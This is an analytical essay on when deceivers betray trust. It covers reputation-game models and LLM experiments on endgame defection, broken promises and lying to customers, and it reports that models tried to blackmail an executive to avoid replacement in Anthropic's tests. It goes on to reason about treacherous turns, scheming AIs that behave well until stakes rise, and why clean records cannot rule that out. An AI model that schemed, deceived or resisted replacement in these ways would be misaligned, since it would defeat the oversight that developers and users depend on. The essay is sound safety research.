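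In their own model, Paulson and Griffin leave out the stakes and let the gain from an attack change over time. The attacker chooses one date, then collects gains until the target discovers the attack, after which it suffers losses. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should strike immediately or never. If the gain moves up or down at random by a fixed step, the best date depends on the step's size. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten periods, the best date was typically the last period when the step was 5 and usually around the first when it was 50. However, they picked the best date in each run after seeing its whole path, which no real attacker could do.

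Both pairs of researchers tested their models on the same four cases. In one, a Japanese patrol ship collided with a Chinese trawler in 2010 and Japan detained the trawler's captain. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, so the threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China acted too early, because it would have kept this power for years if it had not used it, and was unlikely to keep it after using it. Paulson and Griffin also judge that China acted too early.

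The two models explain the other cases differently. Axelrod and Iliev attribute a hasty Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to high stakes. Paulson and Griffin show that very uncertain future gains would also explain it. Neither paper measured the attackers' estimates, so the cases illustrate the models but do not test them. A single early or late strike is not enough to infer the striker's threshold.

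### The double agents

Axelrod drew on the British use of captured German spies in the Second World War. The classic account is *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* by J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who chaired the committee that oversaw the agents. He wrote it as a secret report at the end of the war, and it was published in 1972. Masterman describes how the British supplied credible messages for the agents to send to German officers, and how these messages eventually served a large deception. He claims that the British thereby "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in their country.

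One of the earliest agents was code-named Snow. According to HistoryNet, his wife denounced him to the police a week before the war began, and he agreed to work for the British to save himself. He contacted Hamburg by radio from prison, while a warder who was an amateur radio operator watched, and soon received orders and lists of questions.

At first the British used the agents to catch other spies and learn what Germany wanted to know. By July 1942 they were convinced that they controlled the entire German network, and they turned to deception. In the terms of Axelrod's later model, this control raised Persistence, because no independent agent remained to contradict the ones the British ran.

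The great occasion was the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The agents' messages helped persuade the German command that the main landing would come further north-east, in the Pas de Calais. According to the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, a review of a history of wartime deception, the threat had to remain credible so that the German 15th Army would stay there in reserve. A book extract published by the bookseller Waterstones explains that the planners also had to keep up the deception after the landings, or the troops waiting for the fake invasion could have moved against the real one. The agents therefore had to remain credible, at least for a while, after telling their most important lie.

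This history fits the advice to save a deception for a large event, but it departs from Axelrod's assumption that the holder of the resource does not control the stakes. The Allies chose the date of the landing, so the deceivers knew exactly when the key period would be, while the Germans had to guess. The case is also a famous success, and cases in which agents lost their value during a long wait are less memorable. The Red Orchestra transmitters are a useful comparison because their controllers did not fully succeed.

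It is also hard to establish afterward that somebody was waiting. When German bombers devastated Coventry in 1940, the British were already reading some German coded messages. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that the government left the city unprotected to keep the codebreaking secret. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this. The problem also changes when the opponent knows that restraint is possible. In the formal model in *Spies in a barrel* (2025), foreign agents moderate their actions because the state learns from earlier ones.

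### Three cases in the adviser game

The threshold models have no receiver who thinks ahead. In the adviser game, a receiver who sees that a heavy period has arrived can become more cautious, which makes waiting to betray less attractive. The results below, newly calculated from the rules of that game, show how much betrayal still falls on the heavy period when there are two periods, one of weight 1 and one of weight 5, and the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

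The mixing condition from the two-period game still applies, but *w* is now the second weight divided by the first. As before, *p* is the chance that a dishonest adviser lies in the first period, and one that waits always lies in the second.

**Both sides know that the heavy period comes second.** Here *w* is 5. In this case, already solved, 63% of dishonest advisers wait, so 63% of first lies happen in the heavy period.

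A coin toss decides whether the light or the heavy period comes first, and both sides see each period's weight when it arrives. Only one period is heavy, so the players know both weights once they see the first. If the light period comes first, 63% of dishonest advisers wait for the heavy one, as before. If the heavy period comes first, *w* is 1/5 and *p* is 0.89, so 89% lie at once. The average of the two percentages is 76%.

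The order is again random, but neither side learns the weight of a period, even after it is over. Each period then has an expected weight of 3, so *w* is 1 and *p* is 0.68. Dishonest advisers lie in the first period 68% of the time and in the second 32%. The heavy period is equally likely to be either one whatever the adviser does, so 50% of first lies fall in it.

| What the players know | Share of first lies that fall on the heavy period | Receiver's average loss over both periods |
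|---|---|---|
| The heavy period comes second | 63% | 1.35 |
| Its place is random, but both sides see it arrive | 76% | 1.37 |
| Nobody ever recognises it | 50% | 1.29 |

The loss is the squared error multiplied by the weight, averaged over honest and dishonest advisers. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would lose 1.50.

Making the date random raised the share from 63% to 76%, because in half of the games the heavy period came first and the adviser had nothing better to wait for. If the adviser cannot recognise the heavy period, the share falls to 50%, the fraction of periods that are heavy. In a game of twenty periods with one randomly placed heavy period, it would fall to 5%.

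Spreading the lies does not make them less profitable. A dishonest adviser earns 2.06 on average when nobody recognises the heavy period, compared with 1.91 when it is known to come second and 1.85 when both sides see it arrive. The receiver still does best when the heavy period goes unrecognised, because it can follow honest advisers more closely.

It also matters which side can recognise the period. Suppose that the order is random and only the adviser sees the weights, as the Allies alone knew the date of the landing. The receiver does not learn the first weight before it acts in the second period. In the equilibrium, every dishonest adviser lies in the heavy period and tells the truth if the light one comes first:

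1. The receiver expects a lie in the first period with probability 1/4. It has most to lose when the period is heavy, which is also the only time a lie can occur, so its best distance from the message is 5/12.
2. After a true first message, the same weighting gives a best distance of 5/11 in the second period.
3. If the light period comes first, a dishonest adviser earns 1.59 by lying at once and 1.66 by waiting, so it waits.
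4. If the heavy period comes first, it earns 1.95 by lying at once and 1.17 by waiting, so it lies.

All first lies now come in the heavy period. The receiver has to be wary in both periods, so it loses 1.47, hardly less than if it ignored the adviser altogether. Not knowing the date does not protect it.

Betrayal therefore spreads over both light and heavy periods only if the betrayer cannot recognise the heavy period even while it is happening, so keeping its date secret in advance is not enough.

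## What language models do near a known end

Researchers have since run similar games with large language models instead of people. These programs learn to write from very large amounts of text, and companies now use them as agents to negotiate, buy goods and answer customers. The experimenter puts the rules in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and reads the model's move from its reply. The prompt can state the last round exactly or leave it out, and the experimenter can repeat a game hundreds of times at little cost. However, the models' training text includes the theory of these games, so a model that makes the move the theory predicts may only be repeating that theory.

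### Ten rounds with the end stated

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six games about shared costs or resources. These ten yielded 7,668 sequences of ten rounds. Every prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number, and labeled the two options with neutral letters such as J and F.

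The table shows how often eight of the models cooperated.

| Model | Developer | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 72 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 90 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 87 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
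| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 61 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 56 | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 68 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 378 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three patterns. *Terminal cooperators*, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, still cooperate more than half the time in round 10. *Strategic exploiters* cooperate more than half the time in round 9 and less than a tenth of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest case. It cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and did not cooperate in any of 61 final rounds. *Unconditional defectors*, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than a fifth of the time in every round.

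These categories don't cover every model in the table. Cooperation by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro collapses in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro's does, but from a level below one half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses almost half of its cooperation in the last round, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, loses none. According to Affonso's summary of earlier experiments, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, and none of the eight models falls in that range.

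Affonso compares the Gemini pattern with the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds up trust in order to exploit it near the end. A simpler explanation fits at least as well. The nine most advanced models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro among them, played only against fixed programs, such as one that follows tit-for-tat. In the standard version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player earns:

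- 30 points by always cooperating,
- 32 by cooperating nine times and then defecting,
- 30 by defecting from round 9 onwards,
- 14 by always defecting.

The best plan is to defect only in round 10. A player can find it in one step of reasoning, by noticing that nobody can punish a defection in the last round. In the 1982 model, both players foresee the end, and defection can begin several rounds before it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round 9 as in round 8. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that also played against other language models and against itself, likewise kept cooperating until the last round, when its cooperation fell sharply. Full backward induction would have produced defection from the start.

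The Claude pattern is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that their written reasons still refer to fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. But Affonso concedes that the models may not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end, and the design cannot show which explanation is right.

A third possibility is that Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 56.9% in round 10 reflects how many of the programs it played were still cooperating. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the other player had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move and ignores the round number. If it kept to these two rates in round 10, about 59% of its opponents would have cooperated in round 9, and it would have cooperated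 with nearly all of those.

Early rounds are a poor predictor of the last one. Against a partner that keeps cooperating, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperate most of the time for nine rounds, so a record of nine cooperative moves barely distinguishes them. Whole-game averages are also poor predictors. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of all rounds, but a model that cooperated at a steady 56% rate throughout would have the same average.

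Affonso also counted words in the models' replies. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. This matches their moves but adds little to them, since a model about to defect will naturally write about defecting.

### Random and hidden ends

A game that ends at random has no last round known in advance. Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings with six models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They kept Dal Bó's payoffs and told each model that it was an undergraduate taking part in a research project.

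The models' overall cooperation rates were similar to people's. Models cooperated 24.0% of the time in games of exactly four rounds and 37.8% of the time in games with a continuation probability of 3/4, which also last four rounds on average. People cooperated 21.4% and 37.6% of the time, respectively.

This agreement does not hold in the single-round games. A game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a game of exactly one round, and people treated the two alike. But the models cooperated 33.3% of the time in the first and 16.2% in the second. That gap of 17 percentage points is larger than the 14 points between the random and fixed games of four rounds, even though the single-round games had no future rounds that could explain it.

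Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about a possible future led the models to cooperate whether or not there was one. Their per-model figures support this for only two of the six models. The table gives simple averages of those figures.

| Expected number of rounds | Two Claude models, fixed end | Two Claude models, random end | Other four models, fixed end | Other four models, random end |
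|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 82% | 18% | 14% |

The Claude models cooperated about 80% of the time whenever the rules mentioned a chance of continuing, even when that chance was zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every such single-round game. The other four models behaved almost the same whether the ending was known or random, and in the longest games they cooperated slightly less when it was random. The samples are small, with only 32 choices per model in each kind of single-round game. Still, the combined results resemble human behaviour even though neither group of models behaved as people did.

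Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the continuation probability more widely in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Two copies each of two language models and ten fixed strategies played one another in a tournament, and after each of five phases the better-scoring strategies gained copies and the others lost them. The prompt included the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the goal of maximising the total score.

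With these payoffs, cooperating with a grim partner pays only if the continuation probability is at least 1/2.

| Continuation probability | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | yes | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | no | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as the theory recommends, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation made the least sense. GPT-4o mini disappeared from the tournament after the second phase, and Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen out of twenty-four.

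Gemini's fall from 77% to 2% must come mainly from the stated probability. When three matches in four end after the first round, three choices in four are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing anything the opponent does. The 2% might still partly reflect a population full of defectors, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase.

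Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected the models' written reasons for nearly 32,000 moves, and many of these reasons discuss the likely length of the match. They conclude that this reasoning affects the models' decisions. The two models behaved differently despite receiving identical prompts, which gives some support to that view, but a written reason can also justify a move that the model would have made anyway.

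Cooperation fell only slightly when models were not told when the game would end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven models played 400 prisoner's dilemma games of fifteen rounds each, in which players could also exchange non-binding messages. The prompt gave the current round number but not how many rounds remained. Cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five.

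These figures count only valid answers. In the raw records, cooperation falls to 76%. Most of that fall came from one model, Kimi K2, whose replies often reached the length limit before giving a move. The software recorded a defection when this happened, in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the error in a second version of their paper and withdrew the earlier results that depended on it. Counting missing answers as betrayals can thus produce a convincing endgame effect where there is none. Affonso excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1% of the total.

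GPT-5 Mini allows a rough comparison between a stated and a hidden end. It cooperated in only 6.3% of its choices in Affonso's ten cooperation games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not report its cooperation rate separately, but their totals imply a lower limit. GPT-5 Mini made about 1,900 of some 10,500 valid moves. If at least 89% of all those moves were cooperative, at most about 1,150 were defections. Even if GPT-5 Mini had made every one of them, it would still have cooperated about 39% of the time.

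The hidden end may be one reason for the difference, but the games also differed in opponents, rules and the chance to make promises. A direct test would run the same model against the same opponents twice and change only whether the prompt identifies the last round.

### Promises, lies and trust

The games so far measure whether a model stops cooperating, but not whether it first encourages trust in order to exploit it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *When Agents Lie*. They put models into groups of five for ten rounds of six different games. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced an intended action to the group, and then chose its real action, which could differ from the announcement. After each round, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and it saw these ratings in the next round.

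One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each person scores more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement in 100% of cases in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. This is the reverse of the patient deceiver in the adviser game, who keeps promises at first and breaks them later. In a game about contributions to a common fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both started at 97% to 100% and fell to 10% or less by the last rounds.

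Other combinations stayed the same, and only one became less honest over time. In a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, GPT-5.2's rate of dishonesty rose from 10% to more than 33%. Shi and colleagues found no case in which broken promises were concentrated in the last round, though they did not design the experiment to test for this.

The model's private plan often already contained the deception. Where broken promises were most common, more than 90% of them followed a plan to announce one thing and do another. One exception was GPT-5.2 in the game where one player must pay, where only 4.5% of broken promises matched an earlier plan. Such a plan is only text that the model generated before acting, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it does not necessarily show what caused the choice.

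A player can break a promise without betraying anyone, if betrayal means gaining at someone else's expense. In the diner's dilemma, groups made up only of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of their announcements, but they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points, almost the best result the group could reach.

Models can also keep their promises without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although they had all ordered the expensive dish from the start and earned the same 2 points in every round.

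Exploitation did occur when a model that trusted announcements played with models that broke them. A single Llama 4 Maverick among four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.02 points per round, while each copy of Claude earned 2.62. Among four copies of GPT-5.2, Llama earned 0.82 and each copy of GPT-5.2 earned 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth. Llama's trust was there from the start, so the other models did not have to earn it with a clean record before exploiting it.

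*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study from the University of Notre Dame and three other American universities, tests 18 models as customer-service agents instead of as players in a game for points. It covers eight areas, including airline refunds, rental deposits and health insurance claims. In the relevant cases, the customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give, such as a refund to the original card.

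Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model what the customer was entitled to, without mentioning any customer or business interest. They scored only conversations in which the model answered this question correctly, so a false statement about the entitlement could not come from ignorance. They compared three sets of instructions: an honest version, a version with a business incentive but no suggestion of lying, and an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

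Under the incentive alone, some models rarely made false claims, while others did so in several of the eight areas. An explicit instruction to deceive substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models.

The simulated customer begins with high, medium or low trust in the agent. The more it trusts the agent, the more likely it is to accept an explanation rather than check the policy. After each case, its trust falls sharply if it caught a lie and recovers slowly if the conversation was clean. This small reputation game measures separately how often an agent lies and how often its lies work, which a single measure of honesty would combine. Lies are more likely to work on trusting customers by design, because those customers check less, so a higher success rate with them would not by itself mean that an agent was choosing its victims.

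The frequency of lies and their success also changed separately when the researchers trained models further. Training towards honesty reduced lying under the incentive. Training that rewarded effective deception did not significantly increase the frequency of lies under the incentive, but it made lies in the honest version more successful, a change that a count of false statements would have missed.

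### An announced replacement

In all the repeated games, the end comes whatever the players do. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested what models do when they learn of an end they might be able to prevent. A model managed an email account at a fictional company and had a stated goal. From the emails it learned that an executive planned to replace it with another model later that day and was having an affair.

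In one version of the scenario, the model was threatened with replacement and its goal conflicted with the company's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs of this version, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 80%. In other versions, either the threat or the conflict alone could be enough to produce harmful behavior, which was almost absent when the scenario contained neither.

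The announcement therefore changed how the models behaved, but for a different reason than in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where a player defects because nobody can punish it afterwards. A model that resorts to blackmail is trying to prevent the end. The equivalent in the adviser game would be an adviser who could extend the game by lying, which none of the classic models allows. The scenario also presented the model with the threat, the compromising information and the deadline together, and left it few other options. It does not show how often such a situation would arise, or what a model would do if it learned of its replacement months ahead.

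### What games with points leave out

In the classic models, payoffs define a player's type, but a language model in these experiments receives points that it cannot spend. When Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates with a cooperator in round 10, it gives up 2 points, but nobody has established that this is a real loss to the model. The experiments therefore show how models behave under a set of instructions, not what, if anything, they would betray somebody for.

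The way a prompt describes a game can greatly change how a model plays it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play a bluffing game under three descriptions of the same incentives. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have a number at least that high, and the other player can challenge the claim. With a low number, GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story about claims and bluffs, and 65% to 67% of the time when the prompt used formal or very brief rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 58% of the time under all three. Some of the difference may come from details of the prompts, since only the story used the word "bluff" and the other versions displayed the permitted claims more prominently. Even so, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate is not a fixed trait of the model. The last-round rates in Affonso's table may also depend on the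 description, since Affonso planned to test other descriptions but did not do so at scale.

All rounds in these repeated games also have the same weight, so a model has no key period to save its betrayal for. The Gemini pattern shows that some models change their behaviour at a point the prompt identifies as special. It does not show that they would wait for a high-stakes round in the middle of a long game or recognise one that nobody announced, which is the harder question for trust in deployed systems.

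Finally, the figures for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 27 percentage points in round 10. The most recent models that Affonso tested with a stated end are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The customer-service study includes later models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it measures lies to customers, not moves near a stated last round.

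## What a clean low-stakes record says about an AI at high stakes

Suppose a company has used an AI agent for a year to answer customers and pay small invoices, and nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. The company is considering giving it control of all payments. In the adviser game, the invoices would be periods of weight 1, and control of all payments would be the key period. The dishonest type corresponds to a *misaligned* system, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers and users. The clean year is evidence against misalignment only to the extent that a misaligned agent would have been caught doing something wrong during it.

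### A floor that no record can lower

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being misaligned before anyone sees its record. Suppose also that 60% of misaligned systems would behave well while the stakes are low and betray when they rise, and the other 40% would eventually misbehave at low stakes. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned. A long enough low-stakes record exposes 40 of the misaligned systems. The remaining 960 systems have identical clean records, and 60 of them are misaligned. The probability of misalignment is now 60/960, or about 6.3%, and further clean work at low stakes cannot reduce it.

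The table shows how quickly a record reaches this floor if each of the 40 slips on one task in a thousand and someone notices every slip.

| Tasks without a slip | Chance that the system is misaligned | Chance that it is waiting for high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The first few thousand tasks provide nearly all the evidence. A misaligned system produces a clean record of any length at least 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. The odds of alignment therefore rise from 9:1 to at most 15:1.

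A clean record slightly raises the chance that the system is waiting to betray, because it rules out systems that slip. If slipping systems would do little harm in the key period, the record makes a betrayal there slightly more likely. If they too would seize a large opportunity, the record lowers the chance of betrayal from 10% to 6.3%.

In general, if *m* is the initial chance of misalignment and *s* is the share of misaligned systems that would wait, the floor is *ms*/(1 − *m* + *ms*). With *m* at 10%, the floor is 1.1% if *s* is 10% and 9.1% if *s* is 90%. The example assumes that *s* is 60%, but for a given *m* the floor depends only on the average share, so it is also 6.3% if *s* is equally likely to be 20% or 100%.

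The adviser game gives a reason to expect that a high share of misaligned systems would behave well while stakes are low. When the receiver starts out 90% confident that the adviser is honest, every dishonest adviser waits if the later period weighs at least 1.8 times as much as the present one. A clean record then cannot lower the chance of dishonesty below the original 10%. Real systems may not play this well. An impatient misaligned system would reveal itself by taking a small gain at once, and an error-prone one would give itself away by accident while trying to wait.

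The floor limits what the company can sensibly risk. Suppose that giving the agent control of payments gains the company 1 unit if the agent is aligned and loses it *L* units if the agent betrays. At odds of 15 to 1 in favor of alignment, the company should hand over control only if *L* is below 15, and another year of clean invoices would not change that limit. Letting the agent keep paying invoices may still be sensible, since even a system waiting to betray pays them correctly.

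Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this contrast in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Delegating every possible decision to an agent is rational only for someone who expects its values to match their own almost perfectly, but delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational even if the agent is significantly misaligned. They also point out that an agent with greater *reach*, meaning more available acts, faces different problems. People often extend an agent's reach because of its good record, and it then faces problems unlike those on which it earned that record.

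### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simpler way to read a record with no failures, called the *rule of three*. If *n* trials have produced no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This is less than 5% if *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

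A million clean invoices thus put the failure rate on invoices below three in a million. This is compatible with a 6.3% chance of misalignment, because a misaligned system that is waiting for higher stakes never fails at invoices. The bound applies to future work only if conditions stay the same, and a rise in the stakes is the change that such a system responds to.

Suppose 20 of the million tasks were as important as the one the company is now considering. From those 20 trials, the exact version of the rule puts the failure rate on such tasks below 14%. The other 999,980 tasks would lower that bound only if the agent could not tell the two kinds apart, which is what hidden tests try to ensure.

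The rule also assumes people notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the bound for a million tasks rises to thirty in a million. The trials must also be independent. A thousand copies of one model that respond the same way to the same request may amount to a single trial.

### Why an AI might behave well until it matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this worry widely known in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the change in behavior a *treacherous turn*. While an AI is too weak to resist its developers, it has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims, because the developers could otherwise correct it or switch it off. That reason disappears once the AI is strong enough to resist. Friendly and unfriendly systems would therefore both behave well while weak, which is called pooling in the reputation models.

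*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether ordinary training could produce such a system. Carlsmith uses *schemer* for an AI that understands how its developers train it and performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Performing well may be a good way to gain power, whatever the AI wants the power for. If so, a very wide variety of goals would lead to good performance, while a non-schemer would need much more specific goals to perform equally well. Training might therefore give the AI a schemer's goal.

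Carlsmith estimates, as a personal judgement, that a model has about a 25% chance of performing well in training in order to gain power later, if it is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation and is trained with standard methods. He thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models, and that developers could reduce it in fairly simple ways, such as training on shorter tasks.

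One assumption the argument shares with the reputation models is that goals last, as a player's type does, but training keeps changing an AI. Carlsmith doubts that good performance would reliably protect a schemer's goals, because further training may alter them anyway. He adds an objection he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace, that if schemers behave identically whatever they want, nothing in training holds a particular goal in place, so it may drift.

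A scheming AI must also judge whether an apparent opportunity is real or a trap, whereas the dishonest adviser sees how much is at stake in each period. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make real opportunities and traps harder to tell apart, which would force a schemer to spend more effort on checking.

Finally, the schemer must expect a later opportunity worth waiting for. It must care about what happens after the *episode*, roughly the stretch of work over which training rewards it. Carlsmith also asks when the payoff would come, how likely it is that an escape or takeover would succeed, and how much the system would give up by behaving well until then.

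The probabilities of these conditions multiply. If a schemer's goals have an even chance of lasting, an opportunity has an even chance of coming, and an attempt would succeed one time in five, then waiting succeeds one time in twenty. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if success is worth more than twenty times what the system gives up in the meantime.

Some systems may give up very little by behaving well, as Carlsmith accepts. A dishonest adviser gives up a real gain whenever it tells a trusting receiver the truth, but an AI that processes refunds may have no use for a wrong refund, whatever its goals. For such a model, a one-in-twenty chance is enough, and it needs little patience to keep a clean record.

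### Habits, copies and successors

The wait-and-betray argument treats an AI as a player that chooses a plan, but training may work more like habit formation. Training strengthens whatever tendencies produce good conduct over a huge number of varied tasks, and these may carry over to important tasks without any fresh decision. Carlsmith gives a reason why training might favour a system with such habits over a schemer. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of doing each task well, and look out for chances to defect. This extra reasoning may reduce its performance, and developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

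The problem with this reply is that the same training is consistent with both a habit of behaving well in general and a habit of behaving well only in circumstances like those of training. The last-round results for language models include examples of both, since Claude Opus 4.6 mostly kept cooperating in round 10 and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

Simulations with higher stakes are also only partly reassuring. In case studies from 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe advanced models that, acting as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes settings, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. These are individual failures, so they do not show how common such conduct is, but they do show that good behaviour at low stakes does not always carry over to high stakes.

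Another reply is that the reputation models have one dishonest player with one memory, whereas a language model runs as many copies at once, and each copy usually has access only to its own conversation. The record stays clean only if every copy of a misaligned model holds back. If each copy independently has a one in 100,000 chance of slipping in each conversation, the chance of a million conversations without a slip is about one in 22,000. A clean record of that length would be overwhelming evidence against a model that slips at that rate, and the floor would almost disappear.

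The calculation assumes that copies act independently. But copies of one model share the same trained parameters, so they may reach the same conclusion in similar situations without communicating. Holding back is also easy to coordinate, because each copy only has to do its job. If all copies are disposed to wait, a million conversations test for that disposition hardly better than a few.

Separation is a greater obstacle to carrying out a complicated plan. A model that wanted to undermine safety research through a few well-chosen acts would have to coordinate them across many contexts. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it thinks this would be difficult at present even for a model inclined to try. This difficulty makes a successful betrayal less likely, but it does not make a clean record better evidence.

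A third reply is that developers replace their models, so a model may be replaced before a high-stakes opportunity arises. In the adviser game, doubt about whether the key period will come has the same effect as giving that period a lower weight, and it makes a clean record better evidence. Suppose a model expects to be in use for 26 weeks, and a real high-stakes opportunity arises in one week out of a hundred. The chance that one arises while the model is in use is 23%, so an opportunity of weight 100 has the same effect as one of weight 23 that is certain to come.

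That is still far above the weight of 1.8 at which every dishonest adviser waits. The chance of an opportunity would have to fall below 1.8% before any of them betrayed early. A short period of service therefore makes the record much more informative only if the later opportunity is not much larger than the present one, or if the model assigns it a very low probability.

The horizon may also extend beyond the model itself. Carlsmith considers AIs that value power for AIs in general, and AIs whose goals resemble those of other AIs. He finds several such possibilities more speculative than the basic story, or dependent on more specific goals. Anthropic nevertheless lists the risk that a model might leave weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt later models' training data.

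A known replacement date can also serve as a last period. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of a later Anthropic report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that people who have only one chance often don't act until they are about to lose the option of waiting. A model that first misbehaved in its final week would have a clean record up to that point.

The replies are reasons to put the share of misaligned systems that would wait below 100%, and perhaps well below 60%, but none shows that it is zero. The share also depends on how capable the systems are, because more capable ones can reason with less effort, recognise the right moment to betray more reliably and make fewer slips.

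### What Anthropic infers from earlier models

Anthropic relies on clean records when it assesses whether its models might harm its own work or that of other organisations. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) drew on experience with similar models but left out most evidence from after the model's release, so that the analysis could also apply to later models. In February 2026, Anthropic's general risk report included a section on experience with earlier models, and its separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had an appendix on continuity with past models.

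The April report on Mythos Preview sets out the reasoning:

1. Earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide a coherent harmful goal over a large volume of use, some of it at high stakes.
2. If one of them had pursued such a goal, there would have been warning signs.
3. Anthropic saw none after it released them.
4. Its way of developing models therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they broadly resemble the earlier ones.

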